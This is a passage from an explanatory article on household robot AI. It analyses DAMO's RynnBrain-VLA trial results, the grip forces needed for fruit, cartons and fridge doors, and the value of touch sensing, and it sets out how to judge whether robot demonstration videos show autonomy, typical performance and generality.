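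The weakest part is the assumption that attempts are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot jobs, warns that the jobs in one run depend on the state earlier ones left, so treating them as independent understates the uncertainty. A robot that knocks an orange out of reach can't succeed on its next attempt, and it may also have moved the other fruit.

The same 77% pick rate can lead to very different results, depending on what causes the failures. If 23% of the fruit is in positions where this policy always fails, retrying is useless and the chance of clearing the table stays at 12%. If the cause instead affects a whole session, as a badly aligned camera could, the robot might pick up everything in 77% of sessions and nothing in the rest. It would then clear the table 77% of the time without any retries.

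Real failures are probably a mixture. Flow matching starts from new random numbers each time, so a second attempt won't exactly copy the first, and a failed grasp often shifts the fruit a little. Retries should therefore help, though perhaps less than the table suggests. They also depend on the planner detecting from the next image that the gripper is empty, and DAMO's trials with a human helper hardly tested this.

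### The July trials

In July, Li and colleagues published results for three longer tasks. A two-armed Astribot-S1 robot sprinkled petals from a container (four subtasks) and poured wine into a glass (five), and a pair of Tianji arms with Wuji hands picked up spatulas (three). Each policy had 20 attempts at each task with randomised starting positions, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed every subtask.

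DAMO tested RynnBrain-VLA both as separate policies, each trained on one task, and as one joint policy trained on recordings from several tasks and robots. Because robots have different bodies, DAMO defined a common list of 81 numbers for arms, grippers, hands, torso and head. Each robot uses only the numbers that apply to it, 23 for the Astribot and 54 for the Tianji-Wuji system, and training ignores the rest. Recordings from one robot can then improve the policy's control of another robot's arms, even if one has grippers and the other has fingers.

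| Policy | Petals | Wine | Spatulas | Average success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-VLA, joint | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 91.7% | 82–96% |
| RynnBrain-VLA, one per task | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 86.7% | 76–93% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 73.3% | 61–83% |
| π0.5 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 65.0% | 52–76% |
| Qwen-based policy | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 60.0% | 47–71% |

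The intervals treat each policy's 60 attempts as one sample, which is a simplification because the tasks differ.

The July results are good evidence that RynnBrain is a better starting point for a policy than the plain Qwen model, a question the February trials left open. RynnBrain-VLA, with one policy per task, succeeded in 52 attempts and the Qwen-based policy in 36. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time, and both policies had the same recordings and training settings. The largest gap was in the spatula task, at 19 successes to 10.

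The lead over GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's newer policy, is less certain. RynnBrain-VLA's separate policies had eight more successes, a gap that chance would produce about 11% of the time. The joint policy had 11 more, which chance would produce about 2% of the time. Li and colleagues let each method use its own chunk length, 40 steps for GR00T and 50 for π0.5, to maximize its performance. That seems fair, although the Qwen-based policy is the only one they say was trained with the same data and settings as RynnBrain-VLA.

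Li and colleagues also suggest that robots can "teach each other" through joint training, but there is little evidence for this so far. The joint policy had three more successes than the separate ones, all in the wine task, and matched their success counts in the other two tasks. Its task progress in the spatula task was slightly lower, at 96.7% against 98.3%. It is safer to conclude that one policy can control both robots without an obvious loss, which is already useful because a developer has only one policy to maintain.

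The progress scores also show roughly how far the failed attempts got. In the petal task, RynnBrain-VLA's separate policy averaged 87.5% over 20 attempts with four subtasks each, which makes 70 completed subtasks. The 17 successful attempts account for 68 of them, so the three failed attempts completed only two between them and evidently went wrong early. In the wine task, the four failed attempts completed eight of their 20 subtasks, or two-fifths on average.

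DAMO also tried the policy on the Unitree G1 humanoid. There, the policy controls the hands directly and sends a compressed description of the body's movement to SONIC, a separate controller that coordinates the whole body. The robot successfully pulled a chair in 18 of 20 attempts (90%), compared with 15 of 20 (75%) for GR00T N1.7 with the same controller, a difference far too small to rank the two.

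### Why 77% and 87% don't make a trend

Almost everything about the tests changed between February and July, so the rise from 77% to 87% or 92% does not by itself show progress.

| | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in the main trials | One Franka arm | Astribot-S1; Tianji arms with Wuji hands |
| Starting model | RynnBrain 2B, built on Qwen3-VL | RynnBrain 1.1, built on Qwen3.5 |
| Training recordings | Six pick-and-place tasks on the Franka | A range of tasks on three robots |
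| Instruction | One step with coordinates | The whole job in words, in the published example |
| Definition of success | Picking up the named object | Completing three to five subtasks |
| Attempts per policy | 30 | 60 |

The July tasks are longer, which should make them harder. If every subtask in the wine task had the same chance of success, an overall rate of 80% would require about 96% on each. That isn't directly comparable with February's 77% per pick, because the February robot had to find one particular object among several similar ones. Pouring wine requires careful alignment, but there may be only one bottle on the table. DAMO may also have had many more recordings of each July task.

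The results for π0.5 are a useful check because DAMO used it as a starting point in both sets of trials. Its success rate rose from 47% to 65%, a larger increase than RynnBrain-VLA's. Some of the increase could be chance, and differences in the tasks, robots and training data could easily account for the rest. Rerunning the February bread and bowl trials with the July policy would show whether RynnBrain-VLA itself had improved. Only DAMO can do that for now, since the policy isn't among the models it has listed for download.

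## Grip and force: holding an orange, lifting milk, opening a fridge

In DAMO's February trials, RynnBrain-VLA's gripper nearly always reached the right object first, and most of its failures came after that first touch. Cameras are much less help at this stage. The fingers hide the part of the fruit they are pressing on, and an orange looks much the same whether they squeeze it with 2 newtons or 20. (A newton, N, is roughly the weight of 100 grams.)

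### Position control, force control and compliance

Under position control, a robot moves its joints or fingers to a set position and pushes as hard as its motors allow to stay there. This is ideal for moving through empty air, but on contact a small position error becomes a force. If a finger behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, and an object stops it a distance *e* short of its target, it presses with

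*F* = *k* × *e*.

A stiff finger of 20 N per millimetre that aims 2 mm too far into an orange therefore presses with 40 N.

Force control fixes the force and lets the position vary. The fingers close until they press with, say, 3 N, wherever that happens. The robot must measure or estimate the force to do this.

Compliance means yielding on contact. It can come from soft finger pads, springs in the joints, or software that makes the motors act like springs. A compliant finger has a low stiffness *k*. If *k* is 1 N per millimetre, the same 2 mm error produces only 2 N of force.

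All three can go wrong in a kitchen:

| | Soft fruit | Full carton | Sealed fridge door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position control | A gap slightly too narrow crushes the fruit | A gap that suits a light carton lets a heavy one slip | The arm strains against the hinge if its path is wrong |
| Force control | A safe force for an orange can bruise a tomato | A force set for an orange is too weak | The arm lurches when the seal suddenly gives |
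| Compliance | The fruit can shift between soft fingers | The weight makes the arm sag or the carton tilt | The arm stretches and the door stays shut |

*ForceVLA2* (2026), which presents a policy that combines position and force control, describes position control as the main approach in this kind of work.

Whether to limit a gripper's force or its fingertip movement depends on how the object gets damaged. *Modeling of a Soft-Rigid Gripper Actuated by a Linear-Extension Soft Pneumatic Actuator* describes tests of both. The researchers limited the force to 2 N for a raw egg and a light bulb, which crack under too much force. For bread and cake, which deform instead, they limited fingertip movement to 3 mm.

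### The least squeeze that holds

Suppose two flat fingers hold an object from opposite sides, each pressing with a force *N*. Friction lets each finger support at most *μN*, where the friction coefficient *μ* describes how well the surfaces grip each other. Together they can support 2*μN*. To lift a mass *m* with an upward acceleration *a*, they have to supply *m*(*g* + *a*), where *g* is 9.81 m/s². The least squeeze per finger is therefore

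*N* = *m*(*g* + *a*) / (2*μ*).

If *μ* is 0.5, a plausible value for rubber pads on a dry surface, then 2*μ* is 1 and each finger must press with a force equal to the object's weight. The table uses a 0.2 kg orange and a 1.05 kg one-litre carton.

| Object | Acceleration | Friction coefficient | Least squeeze per finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | None | 0.5 | 2.0 N |
| Orange | 2 m/s² | 0.5 | 2.4 N |
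| Full carton | None | 0.5 | 10.3 N |
| Full carton | 2 m/s² | 0.5 | 12.4 N |
| Full carton, damp | None | 0.25 | 20.6 N |

The robot must squeeze the carton five times as hard as the orange because the carton weighs five times as much. Condensation often forms on a cold carton in a warm kitchen, and it could be a bigger problem than speed. If it halves the friction, the robot must squeeze twice as hard.

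A full milk carton and a nearly empty one look alike from outside, so a policy can't work out from the image alone how hard to squeeze. Always squeezing hard enough for a full carton might buckle an empty one.

The formula covers sliding but not turning. If the fingers grip a full carton 2 cm to one side of its centre of mass, its weight also twists it with a torque of about 0.2 N·m. Wide pads can resist this, but a carton may swing between two narrow fingertips without sliding.

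### How much squeezing fruit can take

Holding an orange takes 2 N, far less than the force needed to break its peel, so a robot has a wide margin for error. *A Transferable Quantitative Framework for Extracting Engineering-Relevant Descriptors from Biological Protective Surfaces* reports tests on the peels of five citrus fruits. The mandarin, the weakest of the five, withstood 7.8 N in a puncture test and 56.9 N in compression. The grapefruit withstood 254.1 N in compression. These results come from single specimens and measure the strength of the peel, not the force at which bruising starts.

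Bruising depends on pressure as well as force. *Learning-Based Slip Detection for Robotic Fruit Grasping and Manipulation under Leaf Interference* reports that the skin and flesh of a Fuji apple can take up to 0.31 megapascals (MPa) without permanent damage. A finger pad pressing with 2 N over one square centimetre produces 0.02 MPa, about a fifteenth of that limit. If only the hard edge of a finger touches the apple, over perhaps 5 square millimetres, the same 2 N produces 0.4 MPa and can bruise it. The gripper in that study tightened a finger when it detected slipping, but the researchers tuned its motors to stay below the apple's limit.

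Tomatoes leave much less room for error. By the formula above, a 0.3 kg tomato needs about 3 N per finger, and *Design and simulation of a gripper structure of cluster tomato* puts the damage-free range at 5 N. In the paper's simulation, the force peaked at 12.5 N when the finger first touched the fruit, then fell within a second. The paper concludes that the gripper protects the tomato, but that peak was well above the damage-free range. Closing the fingers gently may matter as much as choosing the right final force.

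The damage may not be visible for days. In *Multiscale Static Compressive Damage Characteristics of Kiwifruit*, researchers compressed kiwifruit and stored them for 16 days before peeling them. Compressing the fruit by 5% of its width caused no significant browning, but compressing it by 10% caused noticeable browning. In citrus, mechanical injury can rupture oil cells in the peel and make the fruit more likely to rot, according to *Development and Field Validation of a Bivalve-Inspired Nonprehensile End-Effector for Citrus Harvesting*.

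### The fridge door as a lever

Opening the fridge can take far more force than lifting the milk. Engineers at the University at Buffalo tested about 150 refrigerators and found that breaking the door's magnetic seal took 6 to 26 pounds of force (about 27 to 116 N). The first opening of the morning took 20% more force, because cooling lowers the air pressure inside and the partial vacuum grows while the door stays shut.

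The stiffest door needs a pull of 116 N, equal to the weight of nearly 12 kg. If the robot had to pinch a flat door edge and rely on friction, the pulling force would replace the weight in the formula. With *μ* at 0.5, each finger would have to squeeze with 116 N, about eleven times as much as for the carton. A bar handle avoids this because the fingers can hook behind it.

The door is also a lever, so its resistance depends on where the robot pulls. The turning effect is the force multiplied by the distance from the hinge. If the 116 N applies at a handle 55 cm from the hinge, the robot has to supply

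116 N × 0.55 m ≈ 64 N·m.

If the robot pulled at a point halfway to the hinge, it would need twice the force, about 232 N. Small pointing errors matter less here, since an affordance point 5 cm too close to the hinge raises the force by only 10%, provided there is still something to hold.

After the seal breaks, the difficulty is following the handle's arc. By the time the handle has come 20 cm forward, it has also moved 38 mm towards the hinge, so a gripper that holds it firmly and pulls straight back is out of place by that distance. An arm with a stiffness of 10 N per millimetre would push sideways with 380 N, unless the arm or the handle gave way first. At 0.5 N per millimetre, the sideways force would be 19 N, and the door could guide the arm.

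Roboticists showed years ago that a robot can open doors and drawers without a detailed model of each. Jain and Kemp, in *Pulling Open Novel Doors and Drawers with Equilibrium Point Control*, opened a variety of them using an arm with springs in its joints. Georgia Tech's *Robot Masters the Art of Opening Doors and Drawers* (2010) reports that their robot needed only the handle's location and orientation. Karayiannidis, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Model-free robot manipulation of doors and drawers by means of fixed-grasps*, added a force and torque sensor at the end of the arm. Their controller estimated the hinge's position as the arm moved and kept the forces within set limits.

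None of DAMO's main arm trials included a door. The closest published result is the humanoid pulling a chair, which has no hinge to resist the pull.

### From grasp rectangles to contact points

RynnBrain's base models can suggest where and at what angle to grip an object. In February, they did this by giving the four corner points of a grasp rectangle in the image. The rectangle shows the gripper's position, angle and opening width. Dang and colleagues tested this on two public image sets, Cornell-Grasp and VMRD-Grasp. VMRD-Grasp comes from research on scenes with overlapping objects, so it is more like a full fruit bowl.

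| Model | Cornell-Grasp | VMRD-Grasp |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain 8B | 26.6 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| RynnBrain 30B-A3B | 33.6 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | 29.9 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.2 | 10.9 |

RynnBrain led at both sizes, but all the scores are low. Li and colleagues argue that overlap with a reference rectangle need not track grasping success, because most objects can be grasped well in many ways and the rectangle's size depends on the gripper and the dataset's conventions. The scores therefore don't mean that a robot would drop the object three times out of four.

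With an orange, a grasp that fails can score much higher on rectangle overlap than one that works. Suppose the gripper opens to 80 mm and its fingers are 20 mm wide, so the correct rectangle is 80 by 20 mm. Turning the gripper 90 degrees makes no difference to a round fruit, but the two rectangles share only 400 square millimetres out of a combined 2,800, an overlap of 14%. If the rectangle instead keeps its angle and shifts 15 mm lengthways, the overlap is 68%, but one finger comes down on top of a 75 mm orange.

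RynnBrain's February training may have added to the problem. When an image had several possible grasps for an object, DAMO kept only the highest-scoring one, so the model learned only that grasp.

Version 1.1 replaces the rectangle with a contact point and an angle. The "contact point" is the centre of the grasp, midway between the fingers, rather than a place where they touch the object. On the orange, it would be in the middle of the fruit, and the fingers would touch the peel about 37 mm to either side. The angle gives the direction of the line between the fingers. DAMO used 2.6 million training examples for this, many of which it made by rendering simulated grasps from viewpoints where the object and the grasp were clearly visible.

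The new contact-point format has no score. Li and colleagues write that no standard measure exists, and that distance from one labelled point would penalise other points that work equally well. Instead they show examples, including one in which the model picks the handle of a mug and changes its answer when the mug is upside down. The reasoning for switching from rectangles to contact points is sound, but there is no measured evidence that the switch leads to better grasps. Counting successful pickups with each format would settle the question.

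The new output also contains less information. Li and colleagues leave depth, approach direction, gripper opening, collisions and joint limits to the policy, and squeezing force isn't on that list. For a door, Georgia Tech's robot needed roughly a point and an angle, but it had compliant arms to handle the rest.

In DAMO's published examples, the policy's instructions contain neither format. Grasp training therefore probably helps mainly by shaping the model that DAMO later turns into a policy. It may have contributed to RynnBrain-VLA's lead over the Qwen-based policy in July, but DAMO didn't test a version without grasp training.

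### Holding fruit without a sense of touch

Both DAMO reports list camera images and the robot's state as the policy's inputs, but neither mentions a force or touch sensor. They don't specify what the state contains, so it could include motor effort, which would give some indication of force. None of the 81 movement numbers that the July policy outputs is labeled as force.

A robot can still hold an orange this way, and the simplest reason is that its fingers are soft. Suppose the policy has learned to close the gripper to a 70 mm gap, and each finger pad has a stiffness of 1 N per millimetre. A 75 mm orange compresses each pad by 2.5 mm, so each finger presses with 2.5 N, just enough for a 0.2 kg fruit. An 80 mm orange gets 5 N, which is also fine, but a 72 mm orange gets only 1 N and will probably slip out. If the pads had a stiffness of 20 N per millimetre, each finger would press the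 75 mm orange with 50 N.

Limiting the gripper's motor current makes it easier to handle objects of different sizes. The current in an electric motor is roughly proportional to its turning force, so the gripper can close until the current reaches a set value. A limit equivalent to 15 N would hold both the orange and a dry carton. Spread over one square centimetre, that force would produce a pressure of 0.15 MPa, about half of what the apple can withstand. One fixed setting may therefore be enough for everything in the launch videos except the door.

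The policy also learns the operator's habits from teleoperation. If the operator closed the gripper slowly on bread and firmly on a bowl, the policy can learn to do the same when it recognises those objects. But it learns only the movements, not the reasons for them, and it cannot tell when a piece of fruit is riper than the ones in the recordings.

These substitutes fail when the right force changes without a visible sign. At 15 N, the fingers can hold a 1.05 kg carton only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.34, so a damp carton may slide. That force is also three times the tomato's safe limit. *Research Progress on Low Damage Grasping*, a review of food handling, concludes that without extra measures, ordinary electric grippers can hardly avoid some damage to produce.

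Success rates can hide a grip that is too tight. In tests with a sponge and a towel, *OmniVTLA* (2025) found that two policies had the highest success rates largely because they closed the gripper very tightly. DAMO scored its trials on whether the robot picked up the bread, not on whether it squashed it.

### What touch adds

*TacPAC* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant comparison because one of its five tasks was moving several pieces of fruit, and a damaged fruit counted as a failure. The other tasks were moving a potato chip, standing up an empty bottle, inserting a plug, and inserting a computer card. The experiments used one arm with two cameras and a touch sensor in each side of the gripper. Each version of the policy attempted each task 20 times.

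Their system first predicts an action chunk and the camera and touch images it should produce. As the arm moves, a smaller model compares each new touch image with the prediction and adjusts the remaining movements. For example, the fingers can stop closing if they touch the orange earlier than expected. A correction takes about 30 milliseconds, while planning a new chunk takes 629.

| Version of the policy | Fruit | Potato chip | Average of five tasks |
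|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 30% | 60% | 22% |
| Predicts touch but doesn't correct | 50% | 65% | 37% |
| Corrects from touch but doesn't predict it | 25% | 45% | 33% |
| Predicts and corrects | 65% | 90% | 64% |

The average rose from 22 to 64 successes in 100 attempts, far more than chance could explain. The fruit result alone is less certain. Successes rose from 6 to 13, and chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

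In the third row, a policy that reacted to touch without predicting it did slightly worse on fruit than one without touch, and clearly worse on the potato chip. The same pressure on a finger can mean that the grip is going well or that something is in the way, depending on what should be happening at that moment. Adding touch sensors to RynnBrain-VLA would therefore not be enough by itself.

The comparison may also slightly overstate the benefit of touch, since the camera-only version was a weak policy. π0.5, which also used only cameras, averaged 36% on the same tasks. The full system leads π0.5 by 28 points, compared with 42 points over the camera-only version.

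In other tests, the gains from touch ranged from small to very large. *T-WLA* (2026) reports an average of 51.0% with touch and 44.25% without on four delicate tasks, including moving an egg and nesting paper cups. In *OCRA* (2026), the success rate was 90% with touch and 40% without, but two of the three tasks were sorting cups by weight and sorting similar-looking objects by texture, where a robot without touch could do little more than guess.

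Touch can also make up for a blocked view, which matters for a carton at the back of a fridge. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compared touch sensors with a camera on the robot's wrist, giving each set-up 60 attempts per task and keeping the other cameras in both. When the robot had to take an object out of an opaque bag, it succeeded in 81.7% of attempts with touch and 50.0% with the wrist camera. *Why Look at It at All?* (2026) tested a hand without any vision. Using elastic fingertips and simple force sensors, the hand grasped 18 kinds of object with a success rate of 98.3%, although it didn't have to find them first.

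Force sensing at the arm is more useful for doors than touch in the fingertips. *FILIC* (2025) compared policies given only the position of the robot's hand with otherwise identical policies also given an estimate of the force on the hand. The estimate raised the success rate by 33 to 53 percentage points on four real tasks, including inserting a plug and handling a cap. *FD-VLA* (2026) generates force information from camera images and the robot's state, so the deployed robot needs no force sensor. DAMO could try something similar with its existing inputs.

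A touch sensor helps only if the policy uses its signal. *TacInno* (2026) tested this by replacing the signal with a fixed image of no contact. Across 100 attempts at lifting a can, the success rate of FTP-1, an existing touch policy, fell only from 94% to 80%, and at lifting a bottle it rose from 61% to 77%. The paper's own policy fell from 88% to 0% on the can. This shows that it relied on touch, but not that it was the better policy, since FTP-1 lifted the can more often when both had a working sensor.

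A full carton is difficult even for a policy that uses touch well, because the fingers can't feel the weight until the lift begins. *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026) describes a robot that checked its grip before lifting and tried again if the grip seemed unstable. With touch, 164 of 200 lifts succeeded (82.0%), 10.5 percentage points more than without it. On the three heaviest objects, the success rate was only 40% to 60%. A robot could raise the carton by a centimetre, feel for slipping and tighten its grip before taking the milk off the shelf.

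## What can be inferred from a demonstration video

A clip of a robot putting fruit into a basket shows that a robot did this at least once. To conclude that RynnBrain lets robots do household work, a viewer has to accept four more premises:

- No person steered the robot during the take (autonomy).
- RynnBrain made the decisions that mattered (attribution).
- The take is typical of the robot's attempts (selection).
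- The skill carries over to other objects and other homes (generality).

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each is 80% likely and they are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The premises also require different kinds of evidence. For example, a continuous shot can rule out hidden cuts, but it can't show whether the robot could sort fruit in another kitchen.

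### Was anyone steering?

In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, folding a shirt. He then added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. Movement alone is a poor guide to whether a robot is acting autonomously, because a policy trained on teleoperated recordings learns to move the way its operators did.

The same doubt applies to newer videos. In October 2026, the Chinese company Unitree released a promotional video of its H2-X humanoid lifting a car off a trapped person. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, points out that the video never shows whether an operator was steering the robot. It also reports that Unitree claims an endurance of about eight hours, but that the video's caption describes this as standing time.

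Sometimes teleoperation is part of the product. 1X sells a home robot called NEO for $20,000, and according to Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it. A video of NEO tidying a room could therefore be an honest advertisement without being evidence that the robot works autonomously.

The amount of human help can also vary. An operator might steer the arm throughout, take over only when it gets stuck, or just put a fallen orange back on the table between attempts. Most roboticists would probably still call the robot autonomous in the last case, but in a home there may be nobody around to help even that much.

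To show that a robot is acting autonomously, a developer could publish uncut footage with the operator in view, plus a record of what was controlling the arm at each moment. DAMO should be able to produce this record easily. In the software that Li and colleagues describe for the July robots, one control loop handles switching between sources of commands. They don't list the sources, but teleoperation is presumably one of them, since DAMO collected its training recordings that way. Such switching is an ordinary feature and doesn't suggest trickery. It requires the software to track who or what is in control, so DAMO could display that in the corner of the video.

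The best argument that the robot acted autonomously is that DAMO didn't need a human operator. Its February policy picked up the right object in 23 of 30 attempts, so a team could probably film a clean clip with a few pieces of fruit in an afternoon. Secretly steering the arm would risk a scandal for very little gain. Autonomy is therefore the most believable of the four premises for the fruit and orange videos. The argument is weaker for the milk video because DAMO's main arm trials didn't include a fridge.

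Open weights let other people test what a model can do, but they don't show whether the model or a person was controlling the robot during filming.

### Did RynnBrain make the decisions?

Viewers of a video may also credit a model with work that people did. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with a person in real time about drawings and objects on a table. Google later told Bloomberg that it had made the video using still frames and typed prompts. Gemini produced the answers, but people had chosen the frames and worded the questions. In a scene with the hand gestures for rock, paper, scissors, the typed prompt included a hint that this was a game.

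A person could type "pick up the orange" and "place it in the basket" for a robot in a video that presents those instructions as a planner's output. To rule this out, DAMO could show RynnBrain-Plan's sentences next to the footage as the model generates them. It could then repeat the task with a different planner and the same policy. If the robot did just as well, its success didn't depend on RynnBrain-Plan's decisions in particular.

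The robot in the fruit video may not have had many decisions to make. If every piece goes into one basket in any order, a policy trained only on that task could do it without a planner, and a conventional program that detects fruit and always grasps from above might too. In that case, the video would be weak evidence for RynnBrain's planning even if RynnBrain-Plan was running the whole time. A task that requires the robot to take three oranges and leave an identical fourth would be much more informative.

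By late 2026, a robot shown handling household objects could also plausibly be running a general-purpose AI model instead of a specialised robot model. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large independent test of robot policies, found that three frontier AI agents performed about as well as specialised policies when neither group had any training on the specific task.

DAMO's best evidence about which components account for the results is that RynnBrain-VLA outperformed the Qwen-based policy in the July trials. This is a good reason to credit RynnBrain's pretraining for part of the policy's success, but it doesn't show what the planner contributes, since those trials apparently didn't use one.

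For the planner and policy together, there are four combinations worth comparing. Dang and colleagues describe the results of only two:

| Planner | With RynnBrain-VLA | With π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Plan | Picture sequence, no success rate | No result |
| Gemini | No result | Frequent wrong grasps and placements, no success rate |

The two combinations with results differ in both planner and policy. Testing the other two combinations, and counting successes in all four, would separate the planner's effect from the policy's. DAMO evidently had both planners and both policies in its laboratory, so this would have required little more than robot time.

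Open weights help much more here than they did on the question of autonomy. Liu lists RynnBrain-Plan among the models in the launch, so any laboratory with a robot arm and a policy can use it as the planner, swap in another, and count the successes with each. DAMO's own policy isn't among the downloads, but testing the planner doesn't require it.

This only works if people run the tests. Soon after the July release, Alibaba DAMO Academy's page for its 9B model showed 32 downloads in the previous month. That figure is very early and covers only one of the two sites where DAMO published the model. Outsiders have done some testing of the February 8B model, as the perception section described, but those tests didn't involve a robot.

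### Was the take typical?

Tesla's 2016 video of a self-driving Model X opens with a message that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons. In January 2023, Reuters reported on testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software. Elluswamy said the car had followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance, drivers had taken over during test runs, and a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. None of this was in the video. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system, rather than what customers could use at the time.

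Robot makers don't need to fake anything to get a misleading video. They only need to film several attempts and publish the best. If a robot succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* takes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

As the movement section showed, a robot with a 77% pick rate and no retries would put eight pieces of fruit in a basket only about 12% of the time. A viewer might start out thinking that the robot in the video is equally likely to be this one or a much better one that succeeds 90% of the time. The last column of the table shows how confident that viewer should be that it is the better robot after watching one perfect take.

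| Takes filmed | Chance that the 12% robot has a perfect take | Chance that the 90% robot has one | Probability that it is the better robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 90% | 88% |
| 5 | 47% | Over 99% | 68% |
| 10 | 72% | Over 99% | 58% |
| 20 | 92% | Over 99% | 52% |

A video of a robot completing a task is good evidence that the robot is reliable if the team filmed only one take. If the team chose the video from 20 takes, it shows almost nothing about reliability, because a robot that usually fails could also succeed once. The footage would look the same in both cases, so viewers need to know the number of takes to judge how reliable the robot is.

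Editing can also make a robot look more capable than it is. Cuts can remove a dropped orange or a long pause, and faster playback can make a slow robot look useful. At eight times normal speed, a four-minute job fits into a 30-second clip. This is fine if the clip is labelled, but without a label, someone deciding whether to buy a kitchen robot might not realize how slow it is.

DAMO's launch videos gave no success rates. In its July paper, Li and colleagues print the success rate over 20 trials next to pictures of each robot task, so readers can see both a good run and how often the robot managed one.

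For single picks and the longer July tasks, the reports support the videos with trials that count failures as well as successes, which is more than many robot videos come with. But DAMO ran the trials itself, on tasks it chose, and neither report describes any blinding. Someone who sets out the objects and knows which policy will run next could make the scene slightly easier without meaning to.

### Would it work in another kitchen?

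Musk's note about the shirt video also said that Optimus would eventually fold shirts in any environment, without needing a fixed table and a box containing only one shirt. Robot videos often have conditions like these, and viewers tend not to notice them because a table with a box on it looks normal.

To show that the robot's abilities generalize, DAMO would have to test it with objects and rooms that weren't in its training data, ideally chosen by someone else. So far, DAMO has mostly varied where the objects were. Li and colleagues write that the July robots worked in "diverse real-life environments", and show extra tasks such as flipping and delivering objects. But they don't report separate success rates for rooms the policy had been trained in and new ones.

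The planner has somewhat better evidence. RynnBrain-Plan cleared a table without any demonstrations of that task, although a person did the gripping.

RynnBrain-VLA worked on three very different robots in July, but DAMO recorded training demonstrations on each of them, so the result does little to show that the model would work in a new kitchen. A household is unlikely to record demonstrations for its own fridge, as a laboratory can for every new machine.

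Retraining for each new robot seems to be normal even for companies with far more data. *What if robots could share the same brain?* (Wu, 2026) describes Robbyant, a robotics company under Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Robbyant says it collected 90,000 hours of robot recordings and kept 50,000 for training. They cover 20 robot configurations from 17 brands. When the robot maker Leju wanted to use Robbyant's policy on its own humanoids, it still retrained the policy with recordings from those humanoids.

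Generality has the least support of the four premises. The evidence from DAMO's trials doesn't count against it, but very little evidence bears on it directly.

### What a stronger demonstration would include

A more convincing fruit video wouldn't need a better robot. It would mostly need a different way of filming.

DAMO could announce the number of attempts before filming and then publish all of them. If it announced ten attempts at putting eight pieces of fruit in a basket, a robot with a true success rate below 74% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. With 20 attempts, that threshold would rise to 86%. At five minutes per attempt, the film of all 20 would run for 100 minutes, which few people would watch in full, though anyone could check part of it.

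The video should be filmed in one continuous take, with a clock in view and a frame wide enough to show anyone near the robot. Viewers could then tell whether the footage had been edited or sped up, and would have some evidence of whether the robot acted on its own. Captions should state the operator's role and mark when a person took control. The planner's sentences could appear beside the picture, along with the names of both models.

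Failures should stay in the video because a success rate counts them all the same, even though their consequences differ. A robot that misses an orange and tries again delays its owner by a few seconds, while one that drops an open carton of milk makes a mess it may not be able to clean up.

To test generality, someone outside DAMO should choose the kitchen and buy the fruit after DAMO has fixed the software version. That person might bring pears and grapes, or a basket whose handle gets in the way. If the robot has to practise in the room first, the video should include the practice and its duration.

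A livestream meets several of these conditions, since the company can't choose the best take afterwards. In November 2026, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot livestreamed six of its G2 humanoids working a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. According to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), people deliberately made the work harder by putting obstacles in the robots' way, asking them to tell sugary Coke from sugar-free, and shaking a container while a robot was trying to pick up food from it.

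Four of the six robots passed AgiBot's assessment. The robot on shelf patrol was too slow to keep up with the store's turnover. The cleaning robot found a full rubbish bin during the night, left its route and ended up outside the store. This incident was one of the most useful things the livestream showed, and a company editing a two-minute highlight video would almost certainly have left it out.

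### Independent tests on real robots

Even a very good video made by DAMO would still be DAMO's test of its own robot. By contrast, two projects have set up real-robot tests in which evaluators don't know which policy they are watching.

The earlier one is *RoboArena* (2025), which compared seven general-purpose policies in just over 600 pairs of trials. Evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and surroundings. Each ran two policies one after the other in the same scene, without knowing which was which, and recorded a preference. The project combined these preferences into a ranking and found it more accurate than one from the conventional approach, in which a single site tests every policy on fixed tasks. DAMO's trials are much closer to the conventional approach.

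RoboColosseum uses the same idea on a larger scale. Nguyen and colleagues ran it between 17 September and 28 October 2026 with five policies and three general AI agents. They used four kinds of robot: the cheap SO-101 arm, the Franka arm, the two-armed Bimanual-YAM and the Unitree G1 humanoid. Paid, full-time operators ran the trials in places like homes, offices, libraries and food courts.

The test has an Open Track and a Fine-tune Track. In the Open Track, systems attempt tasks they were not specifically trained on, and are compared in pairs using the same robot, instruction, objects and time limit. The Fine-tune Track is closer to what DAMO did in July. Every policy trains on the same 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site, and then attempts that task. The 20 tasks include moving objects, opening drawers and operating a microwave door, which is probably the closest task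 in either project to the fridge task.

After 5,699 Open Track comparisons at 124 sites, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that all the systems struggled to complete tasks reliably. In the Fine-tune Track, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 did best on the SO-101, while π0.5 did best on the Franka and the two-armed robot. A high rank in one track was a poor predictor of a policy's rank in the other.

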